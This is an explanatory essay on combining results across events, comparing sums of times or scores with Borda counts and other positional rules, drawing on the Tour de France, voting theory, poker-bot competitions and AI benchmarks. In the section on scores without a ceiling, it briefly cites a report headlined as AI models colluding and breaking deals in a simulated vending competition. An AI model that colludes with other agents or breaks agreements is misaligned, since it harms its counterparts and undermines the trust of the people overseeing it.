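# Ranking AI systems by finishing places or by margins: Borda counts, positional scoring rules and average scores

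## What changes when places are added up instead of times?

An overall ranking combines the results of many separate contests into a single order. The organiser can add up the competitors' times, test scores or profits, or can keep only the order of finish in each contest and add up the places. The two methods can pick different winners from identical results. The choice between them comes up in sport, in elections and in the leaderboards that compare AI models. The Tour de France, a bicycle race that began in 1903, has used both methods.

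### The Tour changes its rule twice

The Tour de France ranked riders by their total time over all stages in 1903 and 1904. From 1905 to 1912 it ranked them by points for their finishing places, with the lowest total winning. In 1913 it went back to total time, which it still uses. Some accounts, including Piedmont Velo Sports' *1913 tour de france* (2012), wrongly start the points era in 1904. Henri Cornet's official winning result that year was a time, 96 hours, 5 minutes and 55 seconds, and BikeRaceInfo's *1905 Tour de France* dates the switch to 1905.

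The scandal of 1904 prompted the first change. Riders were accused of taking trains, spectators threw rocks and spread nails on the road, and in December the French cycling union disqualified twelve riders, including the first four overall and the winner of every stage. The win passed to Cornet, who had originally come fifth. The times were not entirely reliable either, since confusion at the last checkpoint of the stage into Marseille meant that nobody recorded exact arrivals. Henri Desgrange, who ran the race, wanted something easier to supervise. He shortened the stages so that nobody had to ride at night, and he replaced times with points, which according to BikeRaceInfo was meant to make judging simpler. A judge who awards points for places only has to see the order in which riders finish.

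Points also limit how far one bad day can set a rider back. Hippolyte Aucouturier won four of the six stages in 1904, yet before the disqualifications he stood only fourth, nearly three hours down. He had lost several hours on the first stage to crashes and flat tyres, apparently caused by saboteurs, and his four wins could not make up for that. Every minute of a long repair adds to a rider's total time, but when only places count, he loses at most one place for each rider who passes him during the repair.

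The 1905 rule was a compromise between the two methods. The first rider across the line got 1 point. Each later rider got one point more than the rider just ahead, plus an extra point for every full five minutes between them, up to ten extra points. The stage points on BikeRaceInfo's page contradict its statement that time gaps made no difference to the standings that year. On the fourth stage, Aucouturier beat Louis Trousselier by a little over 24 minutes, so Trousselier got 6 points for second place instead of 2. That left the two men level on 16 points each. On places alone, Trousselier would have been ahead, with 7 points to Aucouturier's 11.

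In 1906 the organisers dropped the extra points, so the size of a gap no longer counted. René Pottier won one stage that year by a minute and a half and the next by more than 45 minutes. Each win gained him one point on the rider who finished second.

Historians give several largely compatible reasons for the return to times in 1913. One is that points made the racing dull. Piedmont Velo Sports explains that a gap of one second did as much damage as a gap of three hours, so riders could let a breakaway group build a big lead without chasing it. Another is the result of 1912, when the Belgian Odile Defraye won with 49 points to 108 for the Frenchman Eugène Christophe. On total time, Christophe would have led until the final stage. Timms writes in *The Strangest Tour de France Rules*, an article for the cycling magazine Rouleur, that the French organisers "supposedly" went back to times for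 this reason. The cycling historian Boyce, in *Top 25 All Time Tours #18*, says instead that Desgrange was worried about team tactics and wanted the strongest individual to win.

Christophe's trouble in 1912 came from the way he rode. He won three stages in a row in the Alps, one of them after riding 315 kilometres alone in front, but he was a poor sprinter. When a large group reaches the line together, a poor sprinter can lose a dozen places in a few seconds. On one flat stage that year, the first thirteen riders all finished in the same time. The winner got 1 point and the seventh rider got 7, while the riders from eighth to thirteenth each got 10.5, the average of their places. Total time would have treated all thirteen alike. Counting places therefore shrinks large time gaps, but it can also separate riders who finished in the same time.

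The first Tour under the restored rule shows how much can depend on it. Philippe Thys won the 1913 race on time, 8 minutes and 37 seconds ahead of Gustave Garrigou and about three and a half hours ahead of Marcel Buysse. Under the old points Garrigou would have won with 45, Buysse would have come second with 48, and Thys third with 57. Buysse won six stages, more than anyone else, but on the ninth his handlebars broke and he came in almost three and a half hours after the stage winner. His whole deficit to Thys is about the size of that one loss. (The recalculated result does assume that everybody would have ridden the same way under points. They probably would not have, given that the old rule's effect on tactics was one of the complaints against it.)

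Since 1953 the Tour has run a points competition alongside the main one. In 74 editions only two riders have won both in the same year, Eddy Merckx three times and Bernard Hinault once. This is an imperfect comparison of the two methods, because the modern points scale favours sprinters by design, giving far more points on flat stages than in the mountains.

### Events, competitors and margins

Stage races, elections and AI tests have the same structure, so the same terms can describe all three. An *event* is one race, task, dataset or benchmark that measures every competitor. A *competitor* is whatever is being ranked, such as an athlete, an AI model or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). The *field* is all the competitors in one ranking. A *margin* is the measured difference between two competitors on one event, in that event's units.

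*Cardinal aggregation* combines the measured values, usually as a sum or a mean. If every competitor takes part in every event, the sum and the mean give the same order, since the mean is the sum divided by the number of events. *Ordinal aggregation* combines only the order of finish in each event. The Tour used cardinal aggregation in 1904, a mix of the two in 1905, when time gaps added extra points, and ordinal aggregation in 1906.

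| | Stage race | Election with ranked ballots | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A stage | A voter | A task, dataset or benchmark |
| Competitor | A rider | A candidate | A model or agent |
| Field | The riders in the race | The candidates on the ballot | The models on the leaderboard |
| Margin | Minutes and seconds | Absent from the ballot | A difference in score |

A voter can be treated as an event, because a ranked ballot puts the whole field in order, as a stage of the Tour does. The election then has to combine many such orders into one. A ballot shows that a voter prefers one candidate to another, but not by how much, so ranked elections have only ordinal aggregation to work with. This is why so much of the theory of adding up places comes from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. A race or an AI test already has the margins, so anyone who ranks by places there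 is choosing to discard them.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, apply this voting view to AI systems that process language. They describe a benchmark as datasets, metrics, and a way to combine the results. They argue that researchers have worked a great deal on the datasets and metrics but very little on how to combine the results, and usually just rank systems by a plain average. Their main objection to the average is that metrics often use different scales, and some have no upper limit.

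They also point out that an evaluator can choose how finely to divide the results. The evaluator can treat a whole task as one event, with one score per system, or treat every test item as an event, rank the systems on each item, and combine those rankings. The second option is like awarding points in a cycling race at every kilometre marker as well as at the finish.

### The same results, two winners

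In a small example from the paper, the two methods rank three systems in opposite orders. Systems A, B and C each have scores on six events, and lower scores are better, as with times. Each cell gives the score and then the place.

| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (3rd) | 0.1 (2nd) | 0.0 (1st) |
| 2 | 5 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) | 3 (1st) |
| 3 | 10 (1st) | 13 (2nd) | 15 (3rd) |
| 4 | 0.02 (2nd) | 0.01 (1st) | 0.03 (3rd) |
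| 5 | 1.0 (1st) | 2.2 (3rd) | 2.0 (2nd) |
| 6 | 0.4 (3rd) | 0.3 (2nd) | 0.2 (1st) |
| Sum of scores | 16.72 | 19.61 | 20.23 |
| Sum of places | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Cardinal aggregation adds up the scores:

- A: 0.3 + 5 + 10 + 0.02 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 16.72
- B: 0.1 + 4 + 13 + 0.01 + 2.2 + 0.3 = 19.61
- C: 0.0 + 3 + 15 + 0.03 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 20.23

The lowest total wins, so the order is A, B, C. Ordinal aggregation first replaces each score by a place and then adds:

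- A: 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 13
- B: 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 12
- C: 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11

Now the order is C, B, A, exactly the reverse. (Adding places in this way gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards the most points for first place and none for last.)

Event 3 is the reason that adding up times gives a different order from adding up places. C beats A on events 1, 2 and 6 by 0.3, 2 and 0.2, a total of 2.5. A beats C on events 3, 4 and 5 by 5, 0.01 and 1, a total of 6.01, so A finishes 3.51 ahead of C. Event 3 alone supplies 5 of A's 6.01. Without it, the sums are 6.72 for A, 6.61 for B and 5.23 for C, so C wins, B is second and A is last, just as with places. Leaving out any one of the other five events doesn't change the order of the sums.

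C wins on places because of where B finishes. A and C each beat the other on three events. On the three that C wins against A, B always finishes between them, so C gains two places each time, six in all. A gains two places over C on event 3, where B is again in between, but only one each on events 4 and 5, which makes four. C therefore leads A by two places overall. A sum of places still contains a kind of margin, which measures the distance between two competitors by the number of rivals who finish between them.

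Measuring distance in places removes almost all of event 3's influence. If C's score there were 1,500 rather than 15, C would still be third on that event and would still win overall. But tiny differences gain influence. The best and worst scores are 0.02 apart on event 4 and 5 apart on event 3, which is 250 times as much. Event 4 therefore hardly matters in the sum of scores, but it counts exactly as much as event 3 in the sum of places, because two places separate the best from the worst on both events.

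Whether A or C should win depends on what the scores measure. If the events are stages of a race and all the scores are in hours, A finished the course three and a half hours faster than C, and it is hard to see why a few narrow defeats should outweigh that. But if the events are six AI benchmarks, each with its own metric, event 3 may dominate the sums only because its metric produces large numbers. With a unit ten times as large, the three scores in event 3 would be 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. The sums would then be 7.72 for A, 7.91 for B and 6.73 for C, so C would win on scores as well, even though every system performed exactly as before.

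Even when all margins are measured in the same unit, a large one can come from ability or from bad luck, as Christophe's two Tours show. In 1912 he gained time in the Alps by climbing better than the others, and the points rule reduced that gain to a handful of places. A year later, when the Tour was again decided on time, a race vehicle hit him on the descent from the Tourmalet, a pass in the Pyrenees, and his fork broke. The rules required him to mend it himself. He walked more than ten kilometres to the next village, spent over three hours on the repair and finished the stage 3 hours and 50 minutes behind Thys. Those minutes counted the same as minutes won or lost by riding. Anyone choosing between the two methods therefore needs to know whether a large margin in the events at hand reflects a competitor's quality or an accident of measurement.

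## When can one large margin decide an average?

A mean over six events gives each event a nominal weight of one sixth, but some events can affect the order far more than others. The gap between two competitors' means is the sum of their margins divided by the number of events. If A's score minus C's is d₁ on the first event, d₂ on the second and so on up to dₘ, then

mean of A − mean of C = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

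This formula uses only the margins. Adding 1,000 to everybody's score on one event doesn't change its margins, so high scores alone don't give an event more weight. Multiplying everybody's score by ten makes every margin ten times as large. An event's real weight therefore depends on its spread, meaning how far apart the results are.

The spreads in the six-event example from Colombo and colleagues, where lower scores are better, are very unequal:

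| Event | Spread (worst minus best) | Share of total spread | Share after dividing event 3 by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3% | 7% |
| 2 | 2 | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 5 | 57% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 14% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2% | 5% |

In the original units, event 3 accounts for more than half of the spread, and A wins. Dividing event 3's scores by ten gives event 2 the largest share of the spread, and C, which has the best score on event 2, wins instead.

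A smaller change would have been enough. C is 1.49 ahead of A over the other five events, but A is 5 ahead of C in event 3. Dividing the event 3 results by k reduces that lead to 5/k, so A stays ahead of C overall until k reaches about 3.4. C overtakes B when k is about 1.4, and B overtakes A when k is about 27. The choice of unit for this one event can therefore produce four different orders. Converting event 3 from minutes to hours, which divides its results by 60, would change the order from A, B, C to C, B, A.

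### Where large margins come from

A mismatch of units is the easiest cause to spot. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case from 54 Atari video games in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. One method they tried, Nash averaging, rates agents against the mix of tasks least favourable to them. On raw scores, it would have put all its weight on one game, Skiing, where every agent scored below −10,000, so they had to rescale the scores in every game to run from 0 to 1 before using it.

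A single extreme result can distort a mean even when every event is measured in the same unit, as when Marcel Buysse's handlebars broke in the 1913 Tour. In AI testing, the extreme result is often a lucky run. Training the same program twice on the same game can give very different scores, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) warns that a few unusually high runs can raise a program's mean above its typical performance.

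A large margin can also mislead even when it is repeatable, if the competitor earned it against a weak opponent or an easy target. Extra runs don't help, because they would produce the same margin, and rescaling doesn't help if the events already share a unit. Whether such a margin should count depends on what the ranking is for.

### Scores with and without a ceiling

Some metrics limit how much one large margin can distort an average. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, always lies between 0 and 1. Two models can therefore differ by at most 1 on any event, so one event can contribute at most 1/m to the gap between their means over m events. With nine events, the limit is about 11 percentage points.

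A lead on one task can decide the order when systems have close averages. GLUE is a set of nine tests of language understanding. On the leaderboard that Colombo and colleagues collected, the systems in second, third and fourth place averaged 88.0, 87.9 and 87.8. A lead of 0.9 points on one task adds 0.1 to a nine-task mean, which is enough to close the gap between neighbouring systems.

Game scores, profits and running times have no such limit, though organisers can impose one on running time by stopping slow runs. In Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The research group Epoch AI explains that the headline score is the agent's mean final balance in dollars over five runs. One run that ends $5,000 above the other four raises that mean by $1,000. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has also set agents against each other. *AI models collude,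 break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports on a contest in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

The Atari games have the longest history of this problem. They became a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Since points in one game mean nothing in another, researchers converted them to human-normalised scores:

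normalised score = (agent − random player) / (average human − random player)

Random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, which puts all the games on one scale, but there is no upper limit. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point to two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, that scored above 50 on the game James Bond. Each beat random play by more than fifty times the human's margin. In a mean over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game contributes 0.91, almost as much as matching the human on every game would.

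Such a result hardly changes the median, which is the middle score when all 55 are in order. If an agent's score on James Bond dropped from 50 to 1, its mean would fall by 0.89, while its median would move at most to the next score down. Agarwal and colleagues take a mean far above the median as a sign that a few games dominate the mean, and they use these two agents as their examples.

The formula can also produce large scores by itself. Where the human barely beats random play, the human score is an easy target and the denominator is small, so a modest gain in points becomes a huge normalised score.

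### Winning by beating the weakest

In poker every margin is already in the same unit, so contests between poker programs show the effect of weak opposition without any confusion over scales. The first tournament of what became the Annual Computer Poker Competition took place in 2006. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006) gives the average winnings per game, in small bets, for each pair of programs:

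| | Against Alberta | Against Bluffbot | Against Monash | Against Teddy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | – | +0.05 | +0.72 | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| Bluffbot | −0.05 | – | +0.53 | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| Monash | −0.72 | −0.53 | – | +1.17 | −0.03 |
| Teddy | −0.41 | +0.19 | −1.17 | – | −0.46 |

Alberta beat the other three. Bluffbot beat Monash, Monash beat Teddy, and Teddy beat Bluffbot, so those three have one win each and only the margins separate them. Monash lost heavily twice, but its win over Teddy by 1.17 almost cancelled both defeats. If it had won that match by 0.10 instead, Monash would have averaged −0.38 and Teddy −0.11, and the two would have swapped places.

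Later competitions ranked the programs in two ways. Under the total-bankroll rule, the program with the highest winnings against the whole field came first. Under the instant run-off rule, the organisers removed the program that had lost the most, recalculated the winnings among the rest, and repeated this until one program remained. The run-off adds up margins too, but chips won from a weak program stop counting once that program is removed.

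In 2012 the two rules produced different winners in two-player no-limit poker, where players may bet any amount. Alberta's program Hyperborean never lost a match, according to *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a member of the Alberta team. Hyperborean won the run-off but came second on total bankroll, behind Little.Rock, which had won a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries.

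The 2017 results contain an even sharper split. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, reports winnings in thousandths of a big blind (one of the game's forced bets) per hand. PokerBot5 averaged +327 against all twelve opponents and came second, less than 3 behind the winner, and Waugh was only about 65% confident in that lead. In the run-off it came fifth, averaging −209 against the four programs above it. If it did equally well against both versions of RobotShark, which entered a separate one under each rule, it must have won an average of about 600 a hand from the other eight opponents to reach +327 overall.

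Whether this is a fault in the total-bankroll rule depends on the purpose of the ranking. In Card Player's *Championship Poker Bot*, Tuomas Sandholm, whose program Tartanian7 won under both rules, said that total bankroll mostly measures play against weak opponents and the run-off mostly play against strong ones. Taking money from bad players is a real skill, and it may be the more useful one for anyone who plays poker for money. A ranking meant to find the program that is hardest to beat should give that skill much less weight.

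The choice of rule also affected what people built. For two-player poker with fixed bets in 2012, the Alberta team's run-off entry played close to an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent can beat on average. Its total-bankroll entry, according to IEEE Spectrum, devised new strategies during play to exploit its opponents. That program came fourth. A program can inflate its margin only against a sufficiently weak opponent, and the team suspected that most of the other entries were too close to equilibrium to have much worth exploiting.

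Recent contests between language models show the same dependence on the field. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 short tournaments at one table, and each model started every tournament with $1,000 in chips. Claude Opus 4.6 gained $15,730 overall and Grok 4 gained $3,705, while the other five lost money. Kimi K2 alone lost $12,558, about 65% of what those two models gained together. GPT-5.4 came fourth by chips but sixth by average finishing place. It made large gains in the nine tournaments it won, more than any model except Claude, but finished low in many of the others.

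I would not read much into GPT-5.4's two positions, though. It lost an average of $21 per tournament, with a standard deviation of $505, so its results are far too noisy to separate it from its neighbours after 50 tournaments. Claude came first under both measures.

*Game Arena* (2026) ranked ten models by their average poker winnings. GPT-5.2 won the most and was also the only model with an advantage over every opponent, so its first place did not depend on the choice of rule.

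### Repairs that keep the margins

An organiser who wants to keep the margins but limit their influence can rescale the events before averaging, or replace the mean with a statistic less sensitive to extreme scores. The table applies the usual methods to the six-event example, first in the original units and then with the event 3 scores divided by ten. The trimmed mean drops each system's highest and lowest scores.

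| Method | Order in the original units | Order with event 3 divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| Mean after min-max scaling | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Mean of z-scores | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Median | A, C, B | A, B, C |
| Trimmed mean | C, B, A | A, C, B |
| Geometric mean | C, B, A | C, B, A |

Min-max scaling sets the best result on each event to 0 and the worst to 1, and places the rest in proportion between them. On event 3, A gets 0, B gets 0.6 and C gets 1. The totals are 3.50 for A, 2.93 for B and 2.83 for C. Every event has the same spread, so units no longer matter. But a trivial difference becomes as large as a serious one, so event 4 counts as much as event 3, as it does in a sum of places.

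The scaling also depends on which systems take part. Suppose a fourth system, D, scores 13 on event 2 and matches the worst existing score on the other five, so that it comes last or joint last on every event. Its 13 widens the range on event 2 from 2 to 10, which shrinks C's advantage there to a fifth. The totals become 2.53 for B, 2.70 for A and 2.83 for C, so C drops from first to third among the original systems.

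A z-score measures how many standard deviations a result lies from the field's mean. This also removes the units, and it limits outliers because no z-score in a field of n competitors can exceed the square root of n − 1. But if one competitor out of 26 is very far above the rest, its z-score is close to 5 and everyone else's is close to −0.2, so the event barely distinguishes between the other 25. Z-scores also depend on the field, since adding a competitor changes both the mean and the standard deviation.

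AgentBench, a test of language models on eight kinds of task, scaled scores differently. According to Lanctot and colleagues, it divided each task's scores by the task's mean score. If weak models joined and halved the mean on one task, that task's weight in the average would double, unless the organisers had fixed the weights beforehand.

Fixed reference points, such as the random player and the human in the Atari formula, avoid this problem, but somebody has to choose them. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, researchers commonly divided scores by those of PPO, a standard training method. Agarwal and colleagues found that this produced very high scores on a few games, which dominated the mean, and they recommended using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. Colombo and colleagues object to normalisation more generally, arguing that it fails to capture how hard each task is and is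 impractical for metrics with no upper limit.

Medians and trimmed means limit the effect of extreme results, but they still need all events to be on a common scale. In the table, dividing the event 3 results by ten changes the trimmed mean's winner from C to A, the opposite of its effect on the ordinary mean.

The median ignores much of the information in the scores, so an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. It is also unstable when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from those runs to see what researchers with less computing power would have reported. Most published studies used 3 to 10 runs, but they would have needed 50 to 100 to get reasonably certain medians.

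Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean instead. It pools all of an agent's runs on all games, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. One score of 50 has no more effect than any other score in the top quarter, but zeros on nearly half the games lower the result. The interquartile mean also needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. The 2025 Atari paper on reinforcement learning agents uses it as its main measure.

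The interquartile mean can discard a real failure as easily as a freak result. If an agent can't play a fifth of the games, all its runs on those games may fall in the bottom quarter and be dropped. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend the optimality gap, the average amount by which an agent falls short of a target, usually the human score of 1. Scores of 1 and 50 both count as no shortfall, so success on one game can't make up for failure on another. However, the optimality gap can't separate two agents that are both above the target on every game.

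On the 55-game benchmark, these measures put the algorithms in different orders. Newer algorithms tended to improve on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level. Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that its agent, EfficientZero, beat the earlier methods it was compared with on the mean, the median, the interquartile mean and the optimality gap.

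The geometric mean multiplies an agent's m scores together and takes the m-th root. Changing the unit of one event multiplies every agent's product by the same number, so the order stays the same. The order of any two agents also doesn't depend on which others take part. Only ratios matter, so halving a score from 0.02 to 0.01 helps as much as halving it from 10 to 5.

Multiplying scores fails when one of them is zero. C scored 0.0 on event 1, so its product is zero, and since lower is better, C would win even with a score of 15 million on event 3. Where higher scores are better, a single zero puts an agent last. The method also doesn't work with negative numbers, so it can't rank poker programs by winnings or businesses by profit.

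When scores are bounded and well above zero, replacing the ordinary mean with the geometric mean may change little at the top of a ranking. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Vote'n'Rank* on GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE, and the top seven systems on each benchmark were the same under both. The rankings differed more further down, and the correlation between the full rankings was 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE, where 1 would mean identical orders.

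## How does the Borda count work, and what does it guarantee?

Rescaling, trimming and taking medians all keep the margins in some form. The Borda count drops them and records only how many rivals each competitor beat. In a field of n competitors, first place on an event earns n − 1 points, second place earns n − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. If a competitor finishes in place r₁ on the first event, r₂ on the second and so on up to rₘ, then

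Borda score = (n − r₁) + (n − r₂) + … + (n − rₘ)

In the six-event example, C came first three times, second once and third twice, so it scores 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. B scores 6 and A scores 5, which is the same order that the sums of places gave.

A lower average place always means a higher Borda score. A competitor's Borda score equals mn minus the sum of its places. C's places add up to 11, so its score is 6 × 3 − 11 = 7. Dividing the score by the number of events gives the competitor's average points, which equal n minus its average place.

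The same points also measure a win rate. A competitor in place r finishes ahead of n − r rivals, so its points on an event equal the number of rivals it beat there. Dividing by n − 1 gives the share of rivals beaten, and averaging that share over the events gives the mean win rate. C won 7 of its 12 comparisons with rivals, or 58%, while B won 50% and A 42%. The field always averages 50%, because every pair produces one winner and one loser on each event. Average place, mean win rate and Borda score give the same ranking as long as every competitor takes part in every event and nobody ties.

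### Borda's argument for equal steps

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and philosopher, proposed this voting method in the 1430s. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer who reinvented it in 1770. *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System* (De Grazia, 1953) translates the memoir that Borda presented to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. The Academy elected its officers by a version of the method for a time, then gave it up, partly because members had learned to manipulate it. Slovenia still uses the Borda count to elect two members of its National Assembly who represent ethnic minorities.

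Borda was attacking plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. His example has 21 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins on plurality with 8 votes to 7 for B and 6 for C, but 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Borda scores reverse the plurality order, with 26 for C, 21 for B and 16 for A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third.

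Borda also had to justify the equal steps between places. Suppose a voter ranks A first, B second and C third. Borda reasoned that the ballot gives no reason to think the voter places B nearer to A than to C, so the step from first to second should count the same as the step from second to third. Since all voters are equal, a given place should also be worth the same on every ballot. Neither the size of the step nor the number of points for last place affects the final order. Borda gave 1 point for last place, while modern practice gives 0.

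This is an argument from ignorance, and it works for ballots because a ballot gives no margins. It is much weaker in a race, where the clock may show that second place was a second behind first and an hour ahead of third. (Many sports use unequal steps, with a bigger gap between first and second than between lower places.)

### Half a point for a tie

A competitor usually gets half a point for each rival it ties with. This is the same as sharing the points for the tied places equally among the tied competitors, as the Tour de France did in 1912. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* (Brandl and Peters, 2018) uses an equivalent score, in which a competitor gains a point for each rival it beats, loses a point for each rival that beats it, and gets nothing for a tie. The scores in every field then average zero, and the order is the same as with half points.

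A mean win rate that counts only outright wins treats a tie as a defeat for both sides, and this can change the order. The difference matters most when an evaluator treats each test question as an event, because a question that is simply right or wrong splits the field into two large groups of tied models. Suppose w of the n models get a question wrong. With half points, a model that got it right beats w rivals and ties with n − w − 1, while a model that got it wrong ties with w − 1:

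- right answer: w + (n − w − 1)/2 = (n + w − 1)/2 points
- wrong answer: (w − 1)/2 points

The difference between the scores for a right and a wrong answer is n/2 whatever w is, so every question has the same weight and the Borda order is the same as the order of accuracy. If only outright wins count, a right answer earns w points and a wrong one earns none. In a field of ten, a question that nine models miss is then worth nine times as much as a question that one model misses. An evaluator may want to reward hard questions in this way, but should do so deliberately, not as a side effect of how the software handles ties.

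### What the pairwise results guarantee

Borda noticed that his score can be computed from head-to-head results alone. If N(a, b) is the number of events on which a beats b, with a tie counting as half, then a's total score is the sum of N(a, b) over all its rivals b, because a's points on each event are the number of rivals it beats there. In the example with 21 voters, C beats both A and B by 13 to 8, so its Borda score is 13 + 13 = 26.

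This lets us compare the Borda count with pairwise majority, which ranks a above b if a beats b on more events than b beats a. A Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, beats every rival by pairwise majority, and a Condorcet loser loses to every rival. In Borda's example, C is the Condorcet winner and A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser.

The Borda count never puts a Condorcet loser first. On each of the m events, each pair of competitors shares one point. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the n competitors average m(n − 1)/2 points each. A Condorcet loser wins fewer than m/2 events against each of its n − 1 rivals, so its total is below m(n − 1)/2. Some other competitor must then be above the average, so the Condorcet loser isn't first.

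The same reasoning shows that a Condorcet winner never comes last. It beats each rival in more than m/2 events, so its Borda score is above average and some other system's score must be below average. The proof does not guarantee that it comes first.

### When the winner of most events comes second

Suppose three competitors, a, b and c, compete in five events. They finish in the order a, b, c in three events and b, c, a in the other two.

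| | First places | Second places | Third places | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The Borda count puts b first and a second, even though a won more events than any other system and is the Condorcet winner, beating each of b and c on three of the five events.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern, with five people choosing a favourite colour, to argue against the Borda count. Three of the five rank blue first, but red wins by 7 points to 6. They find red hard to accept as the group's choice, since a majority would vote to replace it with blue. They hold that an option that at least half of the people rank first should always win.

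Under the Borda count, a competitor facing two or more rivals can win most of the events and still not finish first overall. Borda worked out how large a share of first places guarantees a win. In the worst case, the leader comes last in every event it doesn't win, and a single rival wins all of those and comes second in the rest. With n competitors, the leader is therefore sure of finishing first overall only if it wins more than (n − 1)/n of the events. With three competitors that is two thirds, so a's 60% is not enough. With four it is three quarters, and with 50 it is 98%. Borda also observed that if there are at least as many competitors as events, a competitor must win every event to be sure of finishing first.

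One argument for b is that it was more consistent, since it never came last, while a came last twice. Suzuki, Moretti and Ruellé (2026), in *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking*, recall a 1979 result of Farkas and Nitzan that makes this precise. The Borda winner is always the competitor that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours to be first on every event, because a competitor in place r needs r − 1 swaps on that event. Here b needs three swaps, one on each event where it came second, and a needs four, two on each event where it came last.

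Another argument for b is that places contain some evidence about margins. In the three events that a won, b finished right behind it, but in the two that b won, c finished between them, which suggests that a lost by more than it won by. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the Borda count on these grounds, arguing that a voting rule should be able to respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another, and that the number of options ranked between the two is a sign of that strength.

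The number of candidates between two others is not a very reliable sign of the margin between them. On event 4 of the six-event example, a gap of two places stood for a margin of only 0.02. If a beat b by an hour three times and lost by a minute twice, c's position would give exactly the wrong impression. An organiser who has the margins can check them, but a ranked ballot records only the order, so the number of candidates in between is the only evidence of how strong a preference is.

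Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable options over those with strong but narrower support. Critics complain that it therefore rewards blandness.

I think the case for a is strong in an election but weak in a set of tests. Three voters out of five have a claim to get their way because each has an equal right to a say, but benchmarks have no such right. Their results are evidence about which system is better, and that includes the results against c, which b beat on all five events and a beat on only three. The statistician and economist Peyton Young showed that if each ballot is a noisy estimate of the candidates' merit, and the errors are independent, the Borda winner is approximately the candidate most likely to be the best. Benchmarks that test nearly the same skill tend to make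 the same errors, which violates the independence condition.

An organiser who wants the Condorcet winner, a, to win can still use Borda scores. Nanson's rule removes every competitor with a below-average score, recalculates the scores, and repeats. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so it is never removed. In the example, the average is 5, so the rule removes c, which has 2 points, and a then beats b by 3 to 2.

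### Merging two groups of events

A championship may combine several categories of race, and a benchmark may combine several groups of tasks. If a ranks above b in each of two groups, it would be odd for b to rank above a when the groups are merged. Researchers use the names consistency, reinforcement and separability for the requirement that this never happens. Under the same requirement, if a and b tie in one group, their order in the merged ranking is their order in the other group.

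Any rule that adds up points passes this test, since the total for the merged events is the sum of the two separate totals. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, proved the converse, that any rule which treats all competitors alike and passes the test must be a points system, possibly one that uses further scales of points to break ties. One scale is enough if the rule also meets an Archimedean condition, which requires that enough copies of one group of events can outweigh any other group. A rule that uses second places only to break ties in first places fails this condition, because no number of second places can make up for one first place. Young independently proved a matching theorem in 1975 for rules that pick only winners.

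Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019) use these theorems in *How Should We Score Athletes and Candidates* to explain why so many sports award points. The main alternative they consider is the Kemeny rule, which picks the overall order that differs least from the results of the individual races. Under that rule, a biathlete could come first in every category and still not come first overall.

The five-event example shows why rules that respect pairwise majority run into this trouble. Add six more events, two in each of these orders:

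- a, c, b
- c, b, a
- b, a, c

In the six extra events, each competitor comes first, second and third twice. Any rule that treats all competitors equally and all events equally must call these events a tie, because rotating the names gives the same set of results. The original five events favour a by pairwise majority, but over all eleven, b is the Condorcet winner, beating a by 6 to 5 and c by 7 to 4. Adding the tied events therefore changes the winner from a to b under any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner. The Borda count gives each competitor 6 points for the extra events, so b stays ahead of a, by 13 to 12.

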